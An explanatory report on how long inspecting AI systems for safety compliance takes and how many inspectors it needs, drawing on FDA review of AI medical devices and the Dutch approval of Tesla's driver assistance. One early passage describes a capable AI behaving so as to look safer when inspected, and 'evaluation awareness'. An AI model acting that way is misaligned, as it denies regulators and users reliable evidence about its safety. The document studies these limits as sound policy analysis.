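# Inspecting AI designs for compliance with safety rules: the time and staff it takes

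## What inspecting an AI design involves, and when a finding is out of date

Inspecting an AI design means checking an artificial intelligence system against a rule, with the authority to judge whether the system meets it. The inspector may work for a government agency, an independent assessor or the company that built the system. Governments have long inspected boilers, bridges, medicines and aircraft, and many proposals for regulating AI are based on the assumption that AI can be inspected too. The judgement has to be sound, and the inspector has to reach it while people are still using the version inspected. Both are difficult with frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time, because nobody can tell from a plan how they work and their developers replace them every few months or faster.

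### What there is to inspect, and four ways of doing it

The term "AI design" covers everything that determines how a system behaves. The core of most current systems is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of weights, which a training program sets by repeatedly giving the network examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The training data and method are therefore part of the design. The design also includes the ordinary software around the network: the standing instructions that precede each user's message, the filters that block certain requests, the tools the model can operate, and settings such as how long it may work on a problem. A developer who connects an unchanged network to a payment system has made a new AI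 design, possibly a more dangerous one.

Reading documents takes the least time and staff of any way to inspect all this. These include records of where the training data came from, which tests the developer ran, and who approved the release. The inspector needs no access to the model, and documents are often the only evidence of whether a company followed rules about its conduct, such as requirements to test before release or report accidents. Documents can establish what the developer did and intended. But an inspector who reads only documents can learn no more about how the system behaves than the developer knew, and will learn less if the developer left something out.

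Behavioural testing examines the system itself through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The inspector needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and see outputs, and judges the outputs. A test can prove that a fault exists with a single reply, such as one that gives working instructions for a nerve agent. It can also estimate how often a fault occurs, if the test inputs resemble what real users will send. It cannot prove that a fault is absent, because a model that has given a thousand harmless replies could still give a harmful one to the next question.

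In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley pointed out another weakness of testing. A capable program models its surroundings, including its programmers, and if passing an inspection serves its goals, it may choose behaviour that makes it look safer than it is. At the time, this was speculation about future machines. Researchers now use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, and anyone who tests a frontier model has to account for it.

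White-box access also lets an inspector examine the weights and the network's internal activity. The inspector can record which parts of the network respond to a given subject, train a small detector on that activity, or suppress part of it and see whether the behaviour changes. This can reveal something that never appeared in the outputs. It can also help explain why a fault arose, which helps the inspector judge whether a repair addressed the cause. But a detector finds only what its builder trained it to find, and inspectors cannot yet use a large model's weights to predict everything it will do.

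Formal verification proves mathematically that a program or network has a precisely stated property for every input in a stated range, including inputs no tester would have thought of. It can prove that an output never exceeds a given value, but proving that a model never helps anyone to build a weapon would first require mathematical definitions of "help" and "weapon". A proof also rests on assumptions about the hardware, the surroundings and the property itself, which is why MIRI counted even formal proofs as only "especially strong probabilistic evidence".

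### Why a neural network is unlike a bridge

An engineer can calculate what load a bridge deck will bear from drawings that give its dimensions and grade of steel. People write the source code of an ordinary program, so a reviewer who wants to know when the program refuses a payment can look for the line that refuses it, although in a large program this takes patience and reviewers miss things. The weights of a neural network are not a readable design in this sense. The file records the result of training exactly, but someone who reads it learns almost nothing about when the model will refuse.

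The uses of an AI system can also be harder to predict than those of a bridge, whose engineer knows roughly how much traffic it will carry. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an article by lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) make a comparison with car crash tests, which engineers design to mimic the collisions that are common on real roads. Foundation models learn general patterns in text or images, and other people then use them for many different jobs, so the developer may not know the full range of uses when building the model. Researchers call such models "taskless", and Guha and colleagues ask how a regulator can set a standard for a technology with no particular application. MIRI had made much the same point a decade earlier, arguing that users of a general system have reasons to try it in ever more settings, which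 makes it hard to construct a valid test or even to write the specification to test against.

An AI system changes more after release than a bridge does after it opens. Developers revise AI systems to fix bugs, to keep up with changing data and conditions, and sometimes to fix a vulnerability that an attacker found. Guha and colleagues stress that these updates can change a model's behaviour and the risks it poses.

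### The doubt about feasibility

People have long asked whether anyone could carry out such inspections. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. Several of the regulatory proposals were modelled on existing institutions. One, which Yampolskiy helped put forward, would have created boards like those that review university research in medicine and the social sciences, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. Posner wanted a federal board to review dangerous research projects and forbid those that put human survival at undue risk. Wilson's proposal, possibly the most detailed, was a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research gave reasonable cause for concern.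 If it did, states would have to regulate the research or even suspend it for a time.

The survey describes several obstacles. Law tends to lag behind technology. A board would not know which projects it covered, because attempts to draw a line between AGI and narrower AI had failed. A single country that stayed outside could undo the arrangement, and secret work on AGI would be harder to spot than a weapons programme with its reactors and enrichment plants. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought, however, that cutting-edge research would need investments large enough to notice. Goertzel and Pitt thought governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI evident to everyone. They warned that human-level AGI might then arrive well before diplomats had finished negotiating a treaty.

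In an early proposal for automated inspection, Shulman suggested that machines could police treaties between states, because a machine that can report only violations could have unlimited access to a country's secrets without giving them away.

Sotala and Yampolskiy still favoured regulation because an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes, but they left open which kind of regulation would work. They saw the hard part as getting states to agree and knowing what to forbid. They did not discuss how long a review would take or how many reviewers it would need.

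By 2024 these had become practical questions. Guha and colleagues examined four kinds of proposal then current in the United States (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and asked whether each was technically possible and whether the government had the capacity to carry it out. Among the technical problems, they return repeatedly to updates. A regulator that licenses a model has to decide which updates are large enough to require a new application. Auditing every update would become unwieldy where companies routinely make small adjustments, and it could discourage fixes that everyone wants quickly. Their example is an Australian law, passed after the terrorist attack in Christchurch, that requires social media services to remove violent material expeditiously; the initial proposal gave them one hour. To comply, a service may have to change its algorithms, and a compulsory audit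 of the change would delay the removal.

They found no US agency with the position or the resources to audit AI, and fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs were going into government. They also point to an experiment in which health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation, though training and peer review made them more consistent. Inspectors also need a standard to inspect against. The FBI and the US standards institute began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and a standard that let different live-scan systems work together came out in 1993. New York City twice postponed enforcing its law requiring bias audits of hiring software, after receiving many comments and requests to clarify what the audit should contain.

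Guha and colleagues still favour independent audits of carefully chosen systems, with a public body overseeing the auditors. Their model is the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States, though even that board expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022.

### Inspection time and revision interval

Two quantities decide how long a finding is of use. The inspection time, T, runs from the day on which the developer fixes the version for inspection to the day on which the inspector delivers the finding. The revision interval, R, is the time between changes large enough to put an earlier finding in doubt. Suppose that such changes come regularly, every R days, and that inspection starts on the day of release. When the finding arrives the version is T days old and has R − T days left, so the finding covers a share of its life equal to

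1 − T/R.

If T exceeds R the finding covers nothing, because the developer has already replaced the system that it describes.

The American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and its successor, Opus 5.5, 60 days later, on 22 September. A three-week inspection of Opus 5 that began on its release date would have finished 39 days before Opus 5.5 came out, so its findings would have been available for 65% of the time between the two releases. A 90-day inspection would have finished 30 days after Opus 5.5 came out.

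Real releases do not keep to a timetable. If changes come at random, on average every R days and independently of one another, the chance that none of them falls within T days is

e^(−T/R),

where e is about 2.718. This is the chance that the finding still describes the current version on the day of delivery. With R at 60 days it comes to about 70% for the three-week inspection and 22% for the 90-day one. (If inspectors start on every version on the day it appears, the same expression also gives the share of time, over the long run, during which the version in use has a finished finding behind it, so the two formulas are comparable.) The slow inspection does better here than under a regular timetable because some versions happen to last much longer than the average. Nobody knows beforehand which ones, though, and nearly four times in five the inspectors would deliver a finding on a version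 that was no longer current.

How long R is for frontier models depends on what counts as a change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a capabilities index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year, until February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times, with models staying in first place for a median of about seven weeks. The gaps between record-setting models in Epoch AI's table are uneven, with 96 days between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, 104 between o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 16 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

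| Average revision interval | Three-week inspection, regular / random changes | 90-day inspection, regular / random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 49 days (median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index) | 57% / 65% | none / 16% |
| 60 days (Opus 5 to Opus 5.5) | 65% / 70% | none / 22% |
| 365 days (roughly GPT-4's time in the lead) | 94% / 94% | 75% / 78% |

The first and last rows should be read with care, because the time a model spends in first place differs from its revision interval. A model that loses first place may stay in use unchanged for months, which makes its R much longer than seven weeks. R may also be shorter, because a developer can change the filters, standing instructions or tools between named releases. For a regulator whose rule concerns the most capable model on the market, whichever company makes it, seven weeks is probably the better guide.

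The formula for regular changes also implies that the longer a thorough inspection takes, the less of a version's life its finding covers. For a 90-day inspection to cover half of a version's life, the developer would have to leave each version in place for 180 days. For a finding to cover nine-tenths of a 60-day life, the inspector would have to finish in six days. The inspection can also begin before release, so that only the days after release count against it, but then either the release waits for the inspector or the inspector works on a version that may differ from the one the public gets. The common claim that AI systems change before people can finish assessing them means that T exceeds R, which can be true of one kind of inspection and false of another on the same model.

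### How many inspectors

The number of inspectors follows from the amount of work:

developers × versions a year × person-weeks per inspection ÷ working weeks per person.

If six developers each release six versions a year (one about every 60 days), each version takes 40 person-weeks to inspect, and each inspector works 44 weeks a year, then inspecting every version requires about 33 inspectors (6 × 6 × 40 ÷ 44). Only the pace of release is connected to an observed case; the other figures are illustrative.

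The figure of 33 is an average over the year. Fitting 40 person-weeks of work into three weeks takes 13 or 14 people working on one model at the same time, assuming the work divides up that neatly. If all six developers released a model in the same three weeks, the inspections would take 80 people. The formula also leaves out managers, lawyers and the engineers who build the testing tools.

The 33 inspectors would need to be able to judge a frontier model, and people with that skill are scarce. Guha and colleagues mention that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau planned to hire 25 technologists to support its supervision and enforcement, of which AI was only one part. The number of inspectors needed also grows in proportion to the number of developers the rule covers, so the same assumptions give about 3,300 inspectors for 600 developers instead of six. Guha and colleagues think such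 growth is likely because small models keep catching up with large ones, so a licensing rule written for a handful of systems may come to apply to many more.

### Changes that leave a finding valid

The main objection to this arithmetic is that many changes do not matter. Correcting the spelling in a chat window, for example, does not affect whether the model helps with nerve agents. If only one release in five changed anything the rule covers, R in the Opus example would be 300 days instead of 60, and the finding from a 90-day inspection would be current for 70% of that time. On this view, the pace of releases is a poor guide to the real R, which may be comfortably longer than an inspection.

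That may well be right for some rules. To rely on it, an inspector would first have to know everything that changed, including filters and tools, so the developer would have to keep a complete record and hand it over. It is harder to know which behaviours depend on the part that changed. In an ordinary program, a reviewer can trace which functions call the altered one, but further training can shift the weights throughout a network, and nobody can tell from the new weights which behaviours have changed. The inspector can rerun the old tests on the new version, which is much quicker than a fresh inspection, but matching results are evidence only about what those tests covered. MIRI listed incremental reverification, which aims to recheck a system after a change without redoing the whole proof, among the methods to extend to complex and adaptive systems. Somebody also has to decide which changes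 count as minor, and the developer, who knows most about them, has an interest in the answer.

Some findings last longer because they concern the company. Guha and colleagues describe SOC-2, a cybersecurity certification for which the auditor checks that a firm has rigorous internal controls and follows them, rather than checking the product against a technical standard. They consider this approach far more adaptable. Such a finding can stay valid through several models, but it is weaker evidence about how any one of them behaves.

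Another possibility is to settle the question beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration has begun to let makers of AI medical devices agree with it in advance on limited changes that the original approval will cover. Guha and colleagues doubt that the agency's approach and timelines would suit frontier models, which have a broader scope than medical devices.

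## Medical devices: reviewing AI before sale and approving its changes in advance

No regulator has reviewed AI products for longer than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In July 2026 researchers published a classification of every device on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices. Their main finding was rapid growth concentrated in the specialties that work with images, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the list had 1,614 entries by September 2026. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* reports that radiology accounts for 76% of authorisations, cardiology for 10% and neurology for 4%, and that about two-thirds of the total date from 2022 or later.

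Mesko adds that no device on the list uses generative AI (AI that produces new text or images) or a large language model. The FDA's experience therefore comes from systems with one stated job, such as marking suspected bleeding on a brain scan. Its reviewers can ask for tests that resemble that job, and they know roughly which patients and machines the system will be used with.

### Three routes to market

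A maker needs the FDA's permission to sell most devices that carry more than a low risk, and there are three main ways to get it. The most common is the 510(k), named after a section of the law. The maker has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. If there is no predicate but ordinary controls can keep the risk acceptable, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new class of device. The devices with the highest risk need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical data.

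In 2025 the FDA authorised 3,238 devices of all kinds through the 510(k) route, 27 through De Novo and 41 through original PMAs, according to Emergo by UL's *US FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report*. A successful De Novo device becomes a predicate for later 510(k) submissions, and BioSpace reports that makers of AI devices increasingly use the 510(k) route by claiming equivalence to products that came through De Novo a few years ago. This saves a lot of work, but a weakness in the evidence for the first device can pass to its successors, because each maker has to match an earlier product and need not show again that the whole class of product helps patients.

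A reviewer of an AI device receives documents that describe the device, its intended use, its software and its protection against hackers. The documents also report the maker's own tests, which for an image-reading algorithm typically compare its readings of stored scans with specialists' readings. Reviewers normally judge these results without running the algorithm themselves. Depending on the device, one to six or more specialists take part in the review, each reading the part in their field.

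### How long a review takes, and how much of it is work

The FDA promises Congress and the industry that it will meet target review times in return for the fees device makers pay. It measures these times in "FDA days", which exclude the time a maker spends answering questions. The table gives the targets, the results for submissions from fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024) and the average staff time per review for the following year, all from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*.

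| Route | Target | Share of decisions within the target time | Staff hours per review, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 95% within 90 FDA days | 99% | 104 |
| De Novo | 70% within 150 FDA days | 99% | 717 |
| PMA, without an advisory committee | 90% within 180 FDA days | 98% so far | 2,077 |

In a 510(k) review, the FDA has 60 days to raise any serious problems. If it asks for more information, the clock stops until the maker answers, so the maker's total wait can be longer than the FDA's counted review time. The average 510(k) submission from fiscal 2024 took 139 days in total, against a shared goal of 124, although the agency met its own deadline almost every time. In the FDA's quarterly figures, heart devices submitted in fiscal 2025, with or without AI, have so far averaged 77 days with the agency and 77 with the maker. The slowest fifth took 256 days or more.

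The average 510(k) clearance took about 156 days in the first half of 2026, seven or eight more than the year before, according to an analysis by the investment bank BTIG that MedTech Dive (2026) reports. The average for original PMAs rose from about 402 days to 599, but there were only 23 approvals, and a few outliers account for much of the rise. A draft fee agreement for 2028 to 2032, which MedTech Dive (2026) also describes, would lower the 510(k) goal from 128 days to 112 over its five years. Makers account for about half of the time, so adding reviewers may not be enough to meet that goal.

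Staff hours are a better guide to feasibility than calendar days. A 510(k) review takes 104 hours, or less than three weeks of one person's work, spread over four and a half months. A PMA review takes almost exactly one full-time year, which the FDA counts as 2,088 paid hours. If a frontier model needed an inspection of 40 person-weeks, or 1,600 hours, the workload would fall between those of a De Novo review and a PMA review. That amount of work would not be new to a regulator, but completing it in three weeks would be.

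### Who reviews, and who pays them

The FDA's Office of Product Evaluation and Quality, which houses most of the device review programme, devoted the equivalent of about 1,176 full-time staff to the programme in fiscal 2025. Reviewing applications accounts for only about 340 of them, based on the number of applications of each type and the average hours each takes. Some of the others presumably write guidance or give early advice to makers, who requested written feedback 4,502 times that year. A headcount based only on hours spent on applications, like the estimate of 33 inspectors for frontier models, would be too low here by a factor of three or more.

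Device makers pay a growing share of the cost. Net fees came to $420 million in fiscal 2025, up from $346 million, towards a programme that cost $683 million. Every registered establishment also pays a fee, which is $11,423 for 2026, according to an FDA bulletin. In the evaluation office, the staff paid from general taxation fell from 317 to 224 full-time equivalents in a year, while the number paid from fees rose from 879 to 952. The industry now pays for about 81% of the office's staff, up from 73% a year earlier. The fees don't buy a favourable decision, but the agency negotiates its deadlines with the companies that pay them.

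The total in that office fell by only about 2% despite the federal cuts of 2025. A hiring freeze began on 20 January, and the FDA made 79 of the 83 hires it had promised for the year. Mass layoffs followed on 1 April. Citeline, a trade publisher, reported that they were supposed to spare product reviewers but reached many people whose work is critical to reviews. The annual figure understates a cut made halfway through the fiscal year, and it doesn't show whether the people who left had rare skills. The FDA still kept to its review schedule, making 61 of the first 62 decisions on PMAs filed in fiscal 2025 within 180 FDA days, according to its *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026).

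### Agreeing changes before they happen

A maker who changes a device has to decide whether the change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness and, if so, file a new submission. A company that retrained its algorithm every six months might then wait 139 days for each review, while hospitals kept using the old version. Because nobody may sell the new version before the review ends, no finding comes too late in the sense of the formula 1 − T/R. However, patients wait longer for the new version, and the maker has a reason to put off improvements.

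The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits with the original application by any of the three routes. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker can later make the planned changes without seeking authorisation again. The agency finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024, and Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes devices designed to evolve over time as the most likely to benefit. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), calls for three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact.

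Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, so that a radiologist looks at those patients first. The company trained and tested it on X-ray machines from two manufacturers, and it expects hospitals to buy machines from a third. (The software and all the figures here are invented.)

In the description of modifications, the company states that it will retrain the network with images from the third manufacturer's machines. This will change the network's weights but not its intended use, its adult patient population or the radiologist's role. A description such as "We will improve the algorithm with new data" would be too vague for a reviewer to work out what might go wrong.

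The protocol fixes the test for the retrained software before the company has any results to defend. It might require images from several hospitals that supplied no training images, with two radiologists labelling each image and a third settling disagreements. To pass, the software must have a sensitivity (the share of collapsed lungs it finds) whose 95% confidence interval starts above 85%. If it finds 276 of 300 collapsed lungs, its sensitivity is 92% and the interval starts at about 88%, so it passes. If it finds 55 of 60, its sensitivity is almost the same, but the interval starts at about 82%, so it fails. The plan therefore has to state the number of patients as well as the pass mark. It also has to cover false alarms, because software that flagged every X-ray would find every collapsed lung.

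The impact assessment describes what could get worse. Retraining on the third manufacturer's images may reduce performance on machines from the first two, so the company has to repeat the test on all three. Small losses can also add up. If the protocol allowed each version to be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower the software's sensitivity from 92% to 82% without failing a test. Setting a fixed minimum, or comparing each update with the version the FDA originally reviewed, prevents this.

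If the new version passes, the company records the results, updates the instructions for users and releases it. A company whose version fails cannot lower the pass mark and try again under the same plan. Some changes would need a new submission even if they tested well, such as reading CT scans instead of X-rays or letting the software rule out a collapsed lung without a radiologist. A significant change to the plan itself generally needs a new submission too. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which changes fall outside a plan, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

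The FDA spends no time reviewing each later update, although the company still needs time for its own testing. The FDA also doesn't see the results before the release. It has already judged the test and trusts the company to run it honestly, though it can check the records later. This arrangement seems reasonable when the expected change is narrow and failure would show up in a measurable quantity. It is weaker when the protocol's writers didn't think of the failure that matters.

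### What the review misses

Reviewers of most AI devices never see evidence that patients live longer or avoid complications. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a public trial register and a medical literature database for trials and publications related to the devices that the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. According to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, companies led 32 of the 34 trials, and most of those trials measured accuracy.

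The search may have missed trials that did not name the device or link to its FDA file. A low count is also less of a concern for some products than for others. Nobody would run a mortality trial for software that sharpens an image, and tests on stored scans are evidence of whether an algorithm finds what it is meant to find. But an accurate algorithm may not benefit patients. A correct alert achieves little if the radiologist has already read the scan, and alerts may do harm if so many are false that staff learn to ignore them. The 510(k) route, in which the FDA judges whether a device is equivalent to an earlier one (a predicate), is not designed to detect these problems. Lunde's reasons why companies don't run better trials include the reliance on predicates, financial incentives and the difficulty of organising studies at several hospitals.

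Recalls give a partial view of what happens after sale. In a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest that reviewers could have found some of the faults, but a recall can also be a minor software correction, and the study could not show how many faults a longer review would have caught.

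The remaining devices, the great majority, may work well, or their failures may have gone unnoticed. An algorithm can lose accuracy when a hospital buys new scanners or begins to treat a different mix of patients, even if its maker changes nothing. Detecting this requires comparing many readings with what later happened to the patients. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Public Comment on FDA Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA) VI* asks for the FDA to have direct access to patient registries, without depending on medical societies that take money from device companies. For AI devices, such data would show how the version in use performs on the patients who actually get it, which a longer review before sale could not do. In terms of inspection time and revision interval, a change in the hospital can put a finding out of date just as a change in the weights can.

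### Europe's shortage of inspectors

The European Union relies on notified bodies, rather than a central agency, to review devices before sale. These are independent organisations that member states designate and manufacturers pay. The EU's medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made the requirements stricter and moved much diagnostic software into classes that need a notified body's certificate. Older devices also needed new certificates, so demand rose just as every notified body had to be designated again before it could work under the new rules.

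By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, so about three in four applications were still waiting or had failed. Getting a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. The number of notified bodies for the regulation grew from 36 in January 2023, when the European Commission proposed a postponement, to about 50 two years later. The EU moved the deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk ones and the end of 2028 for most others, provided the manufacturer had applied in time.

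These certificates are not directly comparable with a 510(k), because a notified body also audits the manufacturer's quality system and returns for regular surveillance, which the American figure of 139 days does not include. The EU wrote the stricter rule before it had enough people to apply it. When the queue grew too long, legislators left devices on sale under the old rules so that useful ones would not disappear from hospitals. That was probably right for patients, but it postponed the stricter checks by more than three years.

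The United States has a small version of the same arrangement. Under a 1997 law, the FDA accredits outside organisations to do the first review of eligible 510(k) submissions, to speed up the process (FDA, 2026). The FDA makes the final decision itself, so a shortage of outside reviewers in the US does not stop devices from reaching the market.

### Changes that nobody can list

Advance approval works for the X-ray software because the company can specify the change and everyone agrees on what counts as worse performance. Neither is true of a general-purpose model. Its developer knows that the next version will have more training, but often can't predict which abilities will appear or which behaviors will change. A plan to "train the model further" would be as uninformative as the plan to "improve the algorithm with new data".

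One could drop the list of changes and keep only the protocol. The developer could then alter anything, as long as the new version passed a fixed set of tests. For some changes this might be enough. A tighter filter against instructions for weapons, or a repair to a known weakness, has a purpose that a test can capture. It would be much less safe for a new model. Tests agreed a year ago cover the dangers that people had in mind a year ago, and evaluation awareness could distort the results. Guha and colleagues' doubt that the FDA's approach would suit frontier models looks justified for new versions, and perhaps too strong for small repairs. (The EU's AI Act has its own provision for changes that a provider determines in advance.)

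The FDA has begun to consider a different kind of review for devices with generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked for comments by 19 October. In the announcement, the FDA (2026) describes an approach called competency assessment, inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. Medical schools test students on a wide sample of cases rather than every case they might see, and new doctors then practise under supervision. A device would first go through benchmark tests outside the clinic, and a clinical stage would then confirm that it performs as intended before it reaches patients.

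The comparison with doctors is helpful up to a point. Examiners have long experience of how people's ability at one task relates to their ability at another, and a doctor who can explain a difficult diagnosis will rarely fail at simple arithmetic. Language models fail in less familiar patterns, so a good score on a sample of cases is weaker evidence of how they will do on other cases. A supplier can also replace a model between one shift and the next, whereas a doctor's abilities don't change that quickly.

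The amount of evidence a device needs would depend on the clinical significance of what it does and how autonomously it acts, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Software that drafts a note for a doctor to correct would presumably need less evidence than software that adjusts a dose by itself. The FDA's paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and it sets no expectations. However, the agency plans to issue guidance on AI, among other subjects, in fiscal 2027, Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

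The paper also notes that many such devices will run on another company's foundation model. That model can change even if the device maker carefully records its own changes. According to the National Law Review's summary, monitoring after sale may have to cover the foundation model as well as the maker's own. A maker could require a fixed version in its contract, which would keep the FDA's finding valid until the supplier withdrew that version. The maker would then need a new model and, very likely, a new review.

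## Automated driving: how much testing would be enough

The hypothetical X-ray software in the last section could pass its test on 300 collapsed lungs because each one was a chance to fail. A car's worst failures are much rarer. In the United States, about one person dies for every 92 million miles of driving, so an automated car could be far more dangerous than a human driver and still finish years of testing without killing anyone.

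### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose that a system fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs so many trials that a system with a rate of p would get through all of them only one time in 20:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

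The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If a language model gives harmless replies to a random sample of 1,000 users' questions, this shows only that fewer than about three in 1,000 of its replies are harmful.

Kalra and Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The table gives their results and adds a row for a test in which one person dies.

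| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate below the human rate, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The same, if one person dies | 435 million | 20 years |
| Death rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Injury rate below the human rate, if nobody is hurt | 3.9 million | 2 months |

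A system twice as safe as human drivers would still fail such a test about 78% of the time, because it would kill someone within 275 million miles. The tester would then have to keep driving. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same for 12.5 years. If the maker changes the software every few months, miles driven on the old version count only to the extent that the new version behaves the same way.

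A bigger fleet would shorten the test, but for some purposes no realistic fleet is big enough. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Designers of the most critical aircraft systems aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 computers running at once.

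Butler and Finelli also examined the usual ways of avoiding so much testing. Engineers can record how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs and then extrapolate, but at such low rates the extrapolation itself needs an impractical amount of testing. Or several teams can write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote. This works very well if the versions fail independently. In experiments, however, different programmers tended to go wrong on the same difficult inputs, and testing whether the versions are independent enough takes about as long as testing the whole system directly. (Mathematical proof does not depend on the number of trials, which is much of its attraction.)

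### What the Dutch authority did in 18 months

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. In the European Union, a vehicle authority must approve such a system before anyone may use it on the road. Tesla sought approval from the Dutch authority, RDW, which issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and their components.

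Most of those approvals apply existing rules. According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, those rules don't fully apply to FSD Supervised because it works as a single whole instead of as separate functions. Tesla therefore used an EU procedure for new technology, which requires the maker to show that its system is at least as safe as one that meets the current requirements.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an examination that lasted more than 18 months. RDW's own testing took over 3,000 hours and included more than 1,000 test runs. Its testers drove on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and in extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres that test vehicles had driven in Europe with the system against data from recent Teslas without it. Its data experts checked whether Tesla's data were complete and accurate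 and reviewed the company's statistical analysis.

The 3,000 hours are about 1.4 times the staff time that the FDA spends on an average premarket approval, but an hour of testing may occupy several people, and the total does not include analysis. RDW gives no figure for its staff. It is also hard to tell how much of the 18 months was inspection, because RDW describes a joint test programme with Tesla and does not say when the company fixed the version for approval. The schedule slipped a little at the end. In November 2025 RDW expected Tesla to demonstrate compliance in February 2026, and it approved the system on 10 April.

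Less is public about the documents. Electrek (2026), a news site on electric vehicles, reports that Tesla submitted documentation on more than 400 requirements. According to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, RDW says that commercial sensitivity limits what it can disclose, and Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. This made a dispute in June hard to settle. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reported that Tesla had given RDW its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers considered misleading marketing. The Dutch infrastructure minister replied that Tesla's claim was open to doubt but had played no part in the assessment, according to ANP's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026). Both accounts may be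 true, but outsiders can't check the minister's without the file.

Under the 3/p rule, if nobody died in the 1.8 million kilometres in RDW's evidence, that would rule out only death rates about 250 times the American one or higher. RDW judged that the system met the requirements, relying heavily on the fact that cameras and other sensors check whether the driver is paying attention. It did not claim to have measured a death rate. When RDW announced the approval, it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems. After the minister's appearance in parliament, it said "at least as safe", which is easier to defend.

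### Approval in other countries, and the first updates

The Dutch approval was valid only in the Netherlands. Other member states could recognise it individually, or a committee of all 27 could extend it to the whole EU if at least 15 states with 65% of the population voted in favour.

RDW approved a setting that let the driver choose a speed up to 50% above the limit that the car detected. Traficom asked whether the assessment had taken enough account of deliberate speeding. It also studied sudden errors on slippery roads, where a driver who has let go of the wheel must first take hold of it again, possibly while it is moving. According to Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*, a Swedish official was surprised that the car could exceed the limit at all. A Danish official was impressed by how it handled rush hour in Copenhagen.

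On 6 October Germany's transport minister announced that Tesla had agreed to a margin of 10%. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that RDW approved the change and a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, on 3 November. RDW checked how the car behaved afterwards, classed the changes as minor and left the approval in force. It also informed the nine other states that had recognised the approval by then.

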